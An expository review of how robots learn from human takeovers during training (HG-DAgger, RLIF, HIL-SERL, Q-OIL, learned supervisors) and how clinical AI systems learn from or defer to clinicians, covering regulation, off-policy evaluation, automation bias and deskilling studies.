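Suppose a robot arm drifts off course while carrying a peg to a hole. A person takes over at step 41, steers for 15 steps and hands back control. The robot then inserts the peg at step 70. Four methods learn different things from this run.

| Method | Steps 1–40 (robot) | Steps 41–55 (person) | Steps 56–70 (robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Actions to copy | Not used |
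| RLIF | Experience, with a penalty at step 40 | Experience without penalty | Experience without penalty |
| HIL-SERL | Ordinary experience | Experience, stored twice | Ordinary experience, with a reward at step 70 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Steps 1–25 acceptable, 26–40 bad | Actions to copy | Acceptable |

In DAgger, people label actions while the robot is still steering. They notice a lag between their command and the machine's response, and their labels get worse. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore gives the person full control during a correction. It copies the corrections, so they need to be good.

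*RLIF* (2023) instead learns from the timing of takeovers. Each takeover produces a negative reward, so the method needs neither the task's true reward nor a nearly perfect expert. With a penalty of −1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that propagates the penalty back values it at −0.90 ten steps earlier. The learner is therefore trained to avoid takeovers, which matches the real task only if people take over for the right reasons.

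Luo and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train a robot arm to insert memory modules. The system stores each correction with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and its critic estimates the correction's value from the task reward that follows. This approach requires the fewest assumptions about the supervisor, because a poor correction gets a low value. But the learner has to discover from rewards what the supervisor already knew, and it doesn't use the timing of the takeover.

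The fourth method also learns from the steps at which the person did nothing. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, assume that a supervisor who stays silent finds the robot's behaviour good enough, though not necessarily the best. Their learner fits a cost to every action so that

- cost ≤ 0 for actions the person let pass
- cost > 0 for the robot's last actions before a takeover
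- during a takeover, the person's action costs less than any alternative

and then always picks the cheapest action. In their experiments, the last 15 steps before a takeover counted as bad.

Spencer and colleagues also show that a policy trained only on corrections can imitate every recovery perfectly and still need rescuing arbitrarily often. They compared the two approaches on a one-tenth-scale car taking a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 560 steps, 223 of them under human control, while Expert Intervention Learning needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control. But the HG-DAgger car weaved, with a steering jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. This was probably because most of its training data were abrupt recovery manoeuvres. The periods when the supervisor doesn't intervene therefore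 seem to provide useful information about driving style, at least for one trained supervisor and one corner.

### When people step in

These methods make testable assumptions about people. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded corrections from eight people who supervised HIL-SERL while it learned. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and a critic to score the robot's and the person's actions.

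People tended to take over after a stretch in which the estimated value had levelled off or fallen. Compared with the best available action, the robot's choices just before a takeover were about as good as its choices at other times, so takeovers don't seem to have been responses to its latest action.

The researchers turned this into a simple model of a supervisor, who becomes more likely to step in when the change in value over the last few steps is below a threshold. The best fit used nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, so the value has to fall, not just stop rising, to make an intervention more likely. On held-out recordings, the model caught 61% of interventions, and 17.5% of its predictions were correct. Random guessing at the observed rate scored 8.4% on both measures, and a model based on the latest action scored 45% and 11%. Progress is therefore a better predictor than the latest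 action, but most predicted interventions did not happen, so people evidently respond to other things as well.

This finding counts against any method that penalizes only the last action. RLIF's critic can also penalize earlier actions, and Expert Intervention Learning is designed to, although its fixed 15-step window will sometimes include good actions.

What triggers a takeover also affects comparisons between methods, because most researchers develop their algorithms with simulated supervisors. When Teegavarapu and colleagues made the simulated supervisor react to bad actions, HG-DAgger looked better and HIL-SERL looked worse. Random takeovers favoured HIL-SERL. In a test with four participants and two tasks, only the simulated supervisor that based its takeovers on progress produced the same ranking of six methods as real people did.

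### How good the corrections are

A correction can be better than the robot's planned action but worse than what the robot will eventually learn. Both were common in the study. The critic rated the person's action above the robot's in barely more than half of corrections (51.8%) for one participant and up to 69.9% for others.

The corrections did much worse than the reference policy. The researchers converted values into the number of steps still needed to finish the task. After an average corrective action, the robot would need 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the reference policy's action. For ordinary human demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. Measured from start to finish, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% moved the robot further from its goal.

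Corrections may be worse than demonstrations because they start from awkward positions that the person didn't choose. The critic may also account for part of the gap. It estimates how well the reference policy would continue after each action, so it can undervalue the first steps of a different but equally good solution, and people often preferred such solutions.

The problem grows with the robot's complexity. In *ROVE* (2026), operators in motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets took over a humanoid robot with a 50-dimensional action space. Even skilled operators began by hesitating, pulling back a hand or adjusting to the robot's posture. HG-DAgger, which copied all of this, did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone, and its robot often hesitated too. *ROVE* instead trains a critic to recognise the better stretches of each recording. Over three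 rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

Good corrections are still worth copying. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated a supervisor who never failed, HG-DAgger was competitive with the more elaborate methods, but it fell behind as the supervisor got worse.

### Treating a correction as a preference

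A correction also identifies an action that the person rejected. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store it alongside the action the person chose. Training then pulls the policy towards the chosen action and away from the rejected one, in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. The strength of the pull depends on the situation:

target weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of the person's action − value of the robot's current action)))

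If the critic values the person's action at 0.8 and the robot's at 0.3, the weight is 0.62. Once the critic values the robot's action 0.5 higher than the person's, the weight is 0.38. In states where a person has intervened, human guidance therefore weakens as the robot improves but does not disappear. With values between 0 and 1, the weight's target can't fall below 0.27. Where nobody has intervened, another part of the training pushes the weight towards zero.

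Mo and colleagues compared several readings of a takeover on a real arm. The table gives success rates without human help.

| Method | Use of corrections | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies them | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to experience | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | Adds them to experience and imitates them | 100% | 46% | 66% |
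| HACO | Ranks the person's action above the robot's, without task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| OHP-RL | Ranks the two actions and uses task reward | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The task reward seems indispensable here, since the two methods without it came last on every task. On the sandbag task, SILRI and OHP-RL were almost equal when the supervisor moved the arm back towards the right path. When the supervisor moved it to a safe area instead, SILRI fell to 30% and OHP-RL to 52%. Such a correction shows that the robot was going wrong, but it is a poor example for the robot to copy.

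### A bonus that does not reward getting stuck

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. It adds a small bonus to the task reward for each step under human control, which makes the robot more likely to try similar actions. If those actions turn out badly, the task reward can still lead the robot to try others.

Simply adding a bonus to the reward at each step of a takeover fails, because an ordinary critic passes the value of the bonuses back to the preceding steps and the robot learns to do whatever made the person take over. For example, if the bonus is 0.1 per step, success is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the bonuses from a 20-step takeover are worth 1.82 at its start, more than completing the task.

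Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, saw a similar failure in a driving simulator. Their method, HACO, assigns high value to human actions and penalizes the car for causing a takeover. Without the penalty, the car drove straight for the edge of the road, where a person had always taken over during training. In tests without a person, it never reached its destination.

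Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. After each step, training moves them towards these targets:

task critic: r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic critic, but both critics use the task critic's estimate of future reward, which excludes bonuses. A corrected action therefore gains the 0.1 bonus only once, and none of it reaches the action that led to the takeover. In simulation, success stayed stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, whereas with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew. The policy also imitates the corrections, with a low weight of about 0.1.

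According to Teegavarapu and colleagues, the bonus fades by itself because corrections make up a shrinking share of the stored experience. But the share shrinks slowly, and training on the real arm lasted at most 10,000 steps. If a person controls 4,000 of the first 10,000 steps and none after that, corrections still make up 8% of the data after 50,000 steps.

### Results with real users and real arms

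Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn the tasks within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available.

The tasks on a real robot arm were putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than the other methods', with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers then used Q-OIL for residual learning on a two-armed robot controlled by a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into motions. They compared it with an otherwise identical method that had no bonus.

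| Two-armed task | Success with bonus | Success without bonus | Human control with bonus | Human control without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% of steps | 25.2% of steps |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% of steps | 23.8% of steps |

The bottle result comes from 30 trials and is hard to attribute to luck in testing. The coffee result, 7 successes against 3 in ten trials, could easily be chance. One person supervised the training on the real arm, so a difference between methods may partly reflect how that person behaved in each run. The eight participants in the original study had all controlled robots remotely before, and the robot always started from the same position. Novices, or people supervising a robot in a cluttered home, might intervene at other times and for other reasons.

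The earlier benchmark is HIL-SERL, which appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025 and never failed its developers' test on the memory module. Other groups had less success with it in the ball and sandbag tests, but those groups were developing rival methods, and some stopped training early. Their results suggest that HIL-SERL's original success depended on enough practice and perhaps on skilled operators, but do not show that it would fail with more training.

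### Delay, attention and fatigue

A person needs time to notice a problem and react. If a robot acts ten times a second and the supervisor reacts after 0.7 seconds, the robot takes seven more actions before the takeover. Penalizing the robot at the moment of takeover assigns the penalty to the last of these actions, which may even have been the right response to the danger.

Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they charged their simulated car a fixed penalty for every takeover. It learned to stay where it was. Their remedy was to make the penalty depend on how far the two actions differ:

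penalty = 1 − cos(angle between the robot's action and the person's)

The penalty is 0 if both point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite, so a car that is already correcting its mistake gets a small penalty. With this change, the car reached its destination in 83% of test drives. However, only one training run used the fixed penalty.

*ROVE* moved the penalty from the start of the takeover to the point where the operator had finished adjusting and begun to make progress. The success rate was 65% with the later penalty and 50% with the earlier one, a difference of only three successes with 20 trials each.

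Delay makes takeovers harder to interpret, while inattention mainly makes the absence of a takeover less informative. Suppose 10% of a robot's actions are bad, and an attentive supervisor takes over after 90% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. An action that passes without a takeover then has a 1.1% chance of being bad. If the supervisor watches only half the time, that chance rises to 5.8%, but 83% of takeovers still follow a bad action. A designer who doubts the supervisor's attention should therefore treat the absence of a takeover as weaker evidence that an action was good, but can still learn from takeovers.

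An inconsistent supervisor limits what the learner can achieve, even if the supervisor is always watching. Spencer and colleagues tested this in a racing game with a trained network as the supervisor. The network often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both improved quickly and then stopped improving.

How often a person should step in is less clear. In Spencer and colleagues' driving simulation, a supervisor who intervened too readily spent more effort and kept the car out of situations it could have learned from, while one who hardly ever intervened taught it nothing. Li and colleagues found a success rate of 83% with frequent short takeovers and 40% with rare long ones. But frequent takeovers demand more of the person, and they also affected how the car drove. Because people tend to brake when they rescue a car, the trained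 car drove slowly and gave way too often.

There is little evidence on supervisor fatigue. Li and colleagues argue that frequent demands exhaust the supervisor and lead to late or wrong corrections, but they did not measure this. Their sessions lasted nearly an hour, and participants rested for at least three hours afterwards, so the results are weak evidence about an operator on an eight-hour shift. The operator also has less to do as the robot improves, which may make it harder to stay alert for the rare moments when a takeover matters.

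### Replacing the supervisor with a learned one

If people mostly step in when progress stalls, a machine could watch for the same thing. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained such a supervisor on recordings of successful and failed attempts. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds up the recent shortfalls:

risk = (1 − current value) × Σ 0.9^i × (0.005 − gain in value i steps ago), summed over the last eight steps

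The formula sets the expected gain at 0.005 per step, gives recent steps more weight and lowers the calculated risk near the end of the task. When the calculated risk is too high, the system searches its memory for a similar earlier situation and the more promising state that followed it. A separate policy then steers the robot towards that state. A person can still take over if something looks unsafe.

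Deng and colleagues added this supervisor to HIL-SERL on five real tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. The gain in success is less certain than the reduction in human control, because each average covers only 100 trials and two equally good methods would differ by at least 7 percentage points about one time in six.

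A later paper by the same research group, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. On a partly different set of tasks, UniIntervene and plain HIL-SERL both averaged 83.67%, but human control was 18.8% with the learned supervisor and 54.0% without it. The amount of human control also depends on the operator and the setup. For HIL-SERL on the whiteboard task, it was 30.5% in the first paper and 63.1% in the second.

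Lin and colleagues' new system learns during training which of three controllers to use: the policy the robot is learning, a routine that steers back to a demonstrated path, or a program that plans the task from the estimated positions of objects. It also sets aside periods when the robot must act alone, because a reliable helper could otherwise hide the robot's improvement. The average success rate was 89.67%, and people controlled only 0.77% of the steps.

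Automatic helpers still controlled more than half of the training steps. When the researchers removed the planning program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Much of the human expertise had thus moved from the operator to a program and a demonstration. The 0.77% figure also doesn't measure how much attention a person had to give. The robot took 131 minutes to learn to move a ring from one place to another, and a person controlled it for about 24 seconds of that time, but someone still had to be available to stop unsafe motions.

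### What a learned supervisor cannot supply

A human supervisor brings information from outside the system. In Mo and colleagues' bell task, people stepped in when the arm approached from the side, because it might tip the bell over. An automated supervisor that monitors only estimated progress could register such an approach as an improvement until the bell falls. It would step in only if it had learned from its training data that side approaches fail, and it may learn the opposite if some of them ring the bell.

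People can also invent a recovery. Lin and colleagues describe a run in which the gripper closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL, an automatic supervisor that relies on a single demonstration, returned the arm to the demonstrated path but never reopened the gripper, so the arm moved to the target without the ring. UniIntervene's memory has the same weakness in principle, because it can only suggest states that followed earlier trouble. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unreliable for new kinds of failure, and that poor value estimates can trigger it too early or too late.

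When an attentive person lets an action pass, this is some evidence that the action is acceptable by human standards, whereas a learned supervisor's failure to intervene shows only that the estimated value is rising fast enough. If the learner treats that lack of intervention as approval, or a takeover as a penalty, it trains on the supervisor's errors. It therefore makes sense to let a learned supervisor handle routine stalls and to have people review a random sample of the steps it let pass, including successful ones, because reviewing only the takeovers would not reveal what the supervisor missed.

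## Clinicians beside a system that learns

A robot can change its policy within minutes of a human correction, but medical systems rarely learn this way. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers generally lock AI devices once regulators have authorised them, and that the US had authorised more than 1,500 such devices by June 2026. A locked model learns nothing from the clinicians who use it until its maker releases a new version.

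### Learning in approved batches

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer update a device without a new application if the agency has approved a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their effects. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version of this document, officials gave the example of a system that highlights possible cancers in live images. Its plan allows retraining for speed as long as accuracy stays above set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new review, but a version for a different dose of the imaging drug does because the plan doesn't cover that change.

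A plan can include automatic updates, which the National Law Review equates with continuous learning, and updates that apply only locally. The FDA considers automatic updates more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. Fibresolve, a lung diagnosis system, went through this process with a batch update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the retrained model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients who were not in its training data.

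European rules are less settled. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a significant change can trigger a new conformity assessment, which for most medical AI involves an independent body. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell static models. The EU's AI Act exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and had assessed at the start. EU guidance extends this exemption to the device rules, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, but the guidance is not binding. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act also does not specify how precisely a provider must define future changes.

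In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to August 2028. A proposal from December 2025 would write change control plans into the device law, and legislators were still negotiating it in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but note that they cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee, which excludes open-ended learning.

The insulin app that re-estimates doses every week learns in use only in a limited sense. It updates its estimates for each patient, using an algorithm that stays the same for everyone. This makes it easier to check in advance than a model whose rules change for all patients at once. Kobayati and colleagues tested the app under an investigational authorisation from Health Canada.

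A batch update needs a test to decide whether the new version may replace the old one. Afdideh and colleagues built such a test and tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The original model detected 72.3% of cases, and one retrained version detected 70.2%. That was above the required minimum of 65%, but the drop was larger than the 1.5 points allowed, so the system sent the new version to clinicians for review. The researchers chose these thresholds for illustration.

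The same system compares new patients with earlier ones and raises an alarm if they differ too much. With batches of 500 patients, it detected every switch to another hospital's data and gave no false alarms. But it monitors only the patients' characteristics, not how those characteristics relate to outcomes, and a learner's own advice can change that relationship. If clinicians treat every patient the model flags, fewer of those patients deteriorate. A model retrained on the new records may then learn to treat the warning signs as harmless.

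### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

Before releasing a new treatment policy, a developer has to estimate how well it would work. Records show what happened under the treatment each patient received, but not what would have happened under another. The usual remedy is to give more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen:

weight = (new policy's probability of the recorded treatment) / (clinicians' probability of it)

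Suppose clinicians gave drug A to 900 of 1,000 similar patients and drug B to the other 100, and the new policy would give everyone B. Each of the 900 patients gets a weight of 0/0.9 = 0, and each of the 100 gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. If 80 of those 100 recovered, the estimated recovery rate is 10 × 80/1,000 = 80%. The estimate uses only the 100 patients who received B, so its standard error is 4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if all 1,000 had received B.

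When treatment involves a series of decisions, the weights multiply. If the policy specifies one treatment at each of ten steps, and clinicians choose that treatment 70% of the time, only 0.7^10 = 2.8% of patients match it throughout. Of 1,000 patients, 28 are left. Even these may not count equally. If one of them received a treatment at one step that clinicians choose only 2% of the time, that patient's weight is 0.7/0.02 = 35 times as large as the others'. The effective sample size, which measures how many equally weighted patients would give the same precision, is then

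(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = (27 + 35)² / (27 + 35²) ≈ 3

An estimate that started with 1,000 patients is thus about as precise as one based on three. Records are most informative about policies close to current practice, and least informative about the changes that might improve it. More records make estimates more precise, but they do not correct for facts that the clinician saw and nobody recorded, such as the hidden marker in the earlier example.

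### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the "AI Clinician", the best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from patient records. Every four hours, it recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers estimated that its policy had a higher value than the clinicians' own, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

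In their reply, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues asked whether the records contained everything that had influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate actually depended on, and whether the policy would behave sensibly on new patients. The mortality pattern could also arise because clinicians depart from the usual dose when a patient is getting worse, in which case the departure would reflect the patient's decline rather than cause it.

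A similar problem affects evidence about sepsis alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of an alert system called TREWS that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

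Researchers still train policies on the same 25 combinations. *Smart Imitator*, which learns from imperfect clinical decisions, recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave. Its developers cite clinical trials consistent with this recommendation, which is better support than the records alone could provide. A recent review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still calls for prospective evaluation before anyone deploys such policies.

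Advice that is good on average can also be poor where it matters most. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated an AI system's recommendations on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations improved on the original decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. An advantage can also shrink when a system is applied to new patients. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports an insulin-dosing policy whose estimated reward exceeded the clinicians' by 1.29 points in internal testing and 0.39 points in external validation.

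### Trials of learned dosing

Random assignment avoids these problems because patients in the two groups differ only by chance, but it is rare in this field. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives its main finding in its title. Of the systems that recommend a treatment, those for insulin have had the most trials, probably because glucose sensors show the result within hours.

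In the trial by Ying and colleagues, 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals received insulin for five days. An AI system set the doses for half of them, subject to a physician's approval, and physicians with more than ten years' experience in endocrinology set the doses for the rest. Glucose stayed in the target range 76.4% of the time with the AI system and 73.6% with the physicians, a difference of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 6 points, so the system met their criterion for being no worse than the specialists, but the trial does not show that it was better. The system recalculated each patient's dose daily from new readings, but the researchers do not report retraining the underlying model.

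The weekly insulin app is the stronger example of learning in use. Each week, Kobayati and colleagues' algorithm estimates which doses would have worked best in the previous week. It then recommends a mixture of these and the current doses, giving more weight to the estimated doses when its model explains the data better. By the end, 36% of the app's users had a background insulin dose more than 20% above or below their starting dose, compared with 5% of the control group. The average dose hardly changed because some doses rose and others fell. HbA1c, the marker of long-term glucose, worsened by at least half a point in 2% of the app's users and 21% of the control group.

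However, time in the target glucose range did not differ between the groups, and three earlier randomised trials of similar systems found no improvement in glucose control. The researchers suggest that their own trial succeeded partly because it enrolled patients whose control was poor to begin with.

In insulin pumps, an existing controller already works well. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a small crossover trial in which every patient used both a neural network and the established algorithm. Glucose stayed in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the algorithm. The network did not improve treatment, but it needed only a sixth of the computation.

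### Learning to defer

In the two trials with insulin injections, a physician approved the advice or a patient accepted it. Another arrangement lets the system decide some cases itself and hand the rest to a clinician. In learning to defer, a designer trains two things together: a model that makes decisions, and a rule that chooses which cases go to the clinician. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and Mozannar and Sontag developed the theory in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). In its simplest form, training minimises the average of

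- 1 for each case the model keeps and gets wrong
- 1 for each case the clinician receives and gets wrong, plus a fee c for every case the clinician receives

The best rule defers a case to the clinician when the clinician's probability of error plus c is lower than the model's. This differs from deferring whenever the model is uncertain, because an uncertain model should still keep a case if the clinician is more likely to be wrong.

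Training the two parts together matters when the model cannot be good at everything. Suppose there are 100 common and 100 rare cases, and a simple model can learn either a general rule or a specialised one.

| Who decides | Errors in 100 common cases | Errors in 100 rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the general rule | 20 | 20 |
| Model with the specialised rule | 5 | 60 |
| Clinician | 25 | 10 |

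A designer who trains the model first will choose the general rule, because it makes 40 errors in total and the specialised rule makes 65. Adding deferral afterwards sends the rare cases to the clinician and leaves 20 + 10 = 30 errors. Training the model and the deferral rule together produces a model that specialises in common cases and leaves the rare ones to the clinician, with 5 + 10 = 15 errors. If each referral counts as 0.05 errors, the totals rise to 35 and 20, so joint training is still better.

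The method needs records of what clinicians decided on the same cases, along with the correct answers. It also assumes that clinicians will perform as they did in those records. But a radiologist who used to see mostly routine scans may do better or worse when every scan is difficult. The rule also has to change when the model improves or a different clinician comes on duty.

Tests on recorded decisions have been encouraging. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) trained a deferral rule for an existing AI model. On data from UK breast screening, where two readers normally examine each scan, the combination gave 25% fewer false alarms without missing more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers calculated these results from opinions that clinicians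 had already given, so no clinician worked with the system during the study.

A Swedish trial of 105,934 women tested a simpler division of labour with working radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*). An AI system scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores. This arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading, and required 44% fewer readings. The radiologists also saw the system's marks on suspicious areas, so the extra detections may be due more to those marks than to how readers were allocated. Since a radiologist read every scan, the trial does not show that a system could safely decide cases alone.

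### What a clinician's agreement is worth

A learner beside an expert treats the expert's decisions as evidence. That evidence loses value once the expert has seen the learner's advice. Suppose there are two possible treatments, and a clinician who decides independently picks the better one 80% of the time. If this clinician agrees with the learner, the odds that the learner is right rise by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Now suppose the clinician accepts the advice without thinking in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest. The factor becomes

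(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9/0.6 = 1.5

If the clinician accepts 95% of the advice without thinking, agreement is almost no evidence that the advice is right, with a factor of only 1.03. An override still counts against the advice by a factor of 4, because it happens only when the clinician judges independently.

The physicians in Ying and colleagues' trial adopted 98.9% of the system's recommendations. The system may have been right nearly every time, or the physicians may have stopped checking, and the adoption rate could be this high in either case. The control group helps distinguish these explanations, because its physicians chose doses without the system and their patients did about as well as those treated with it.

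High adoption also makes the records less useful for evaluating other policies. If clinicians depart from the advice in 8 of 760 cases, the records contain almost no patients from whom to estimate the value of a later policy that differs from the current one. A hospital that wants its system to keep learning should therefore have clinicians record their own choice before they see the advice, at least in a random sample of cases. This takes time, but it preserves an independent opinion and lets the hospital see whether clinicians' unaided decisions are getting worse.

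### Following wrong advice

In experiments that deliberately include bad advice, clinicians often follow it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The table gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
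|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions were much more common than they would be with a good system, so these figures measure how people react to an error, not how often errors would harm patients.

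Explanations don't seem to solve the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce the harm, even when the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease.

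The sepsis experiment came out differently. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with advice that was often poor. Physicians who received a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have achieved only 31.8%. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time, although that form might seem to leave more room for independent judgment. The researchers think a weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

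These figures compare using the advice with obeying it, not with having no advice. They do show that a poor recommendation need not lead to a poor decision. The results may differ from those of the mammography study because specialists who treat sepsis daily have firm views about doses, whereas a reader who is unsure about a faint shadow has less basis for rejecting a confident suggestion.

### Whether skills decline

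Over-reliance causes harm while the advice is on the screen, but a loss of skill would remain after the system was switched off. It would weaken every arrangement that counts on the clinician to take over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discussed evidence, which comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres.

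At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the video. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without the tool. The researchers looked only at examinations without it and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

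Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a change over time in the same centres can have many causes. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres became much busier. The total number of examinations, with and without the tool, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. The patients may also have changed. With the tool, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. A tool that helps doctors find polyps should not have lowered the rate, so something else may have reduced it in both groups. Declining skill could also have lowered both rates, if it outweighed the tool's help.

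The study had no comparison centres that never received the tool, so it cannot rule out a general decline. It also covers only three months of exposure. It gives a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it does not establish that AI caused the drop. The clinician's behaviour can change even if the model does not learn in use.

### Assistance that reduced errors

In other studies, clinicians did better with help. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It stays in the background unless it detects a possible error, and the clinician makes the final decision. OpenAI, which studied the tool with Penda, reports that across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without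 it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the paper on this study, estimates that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. The paper also stresses that the results depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine and actively encouraging them to use it. Every clinician surveyed who had used the tool said that it improved their care.

A later randomised trial tested whether patients fared better when clinicians had AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with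 the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, possibly because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, unassisted officers saw 585 patients and assisted officers saw 90.

Expert reviewers of the records from 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Prescriptions of antibiotics and malaria drugs showed no clear difference. Better written plans may not have changed what patients received, or most patients may have recovered either way. A benefit would also have been hard to detect because failures occurred in only about one visit in 50.

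Both studies measured the value of AI Consult's assistance by comparing care with and without it. Neither tested whether the tool improves by learning from the patients it is used with.

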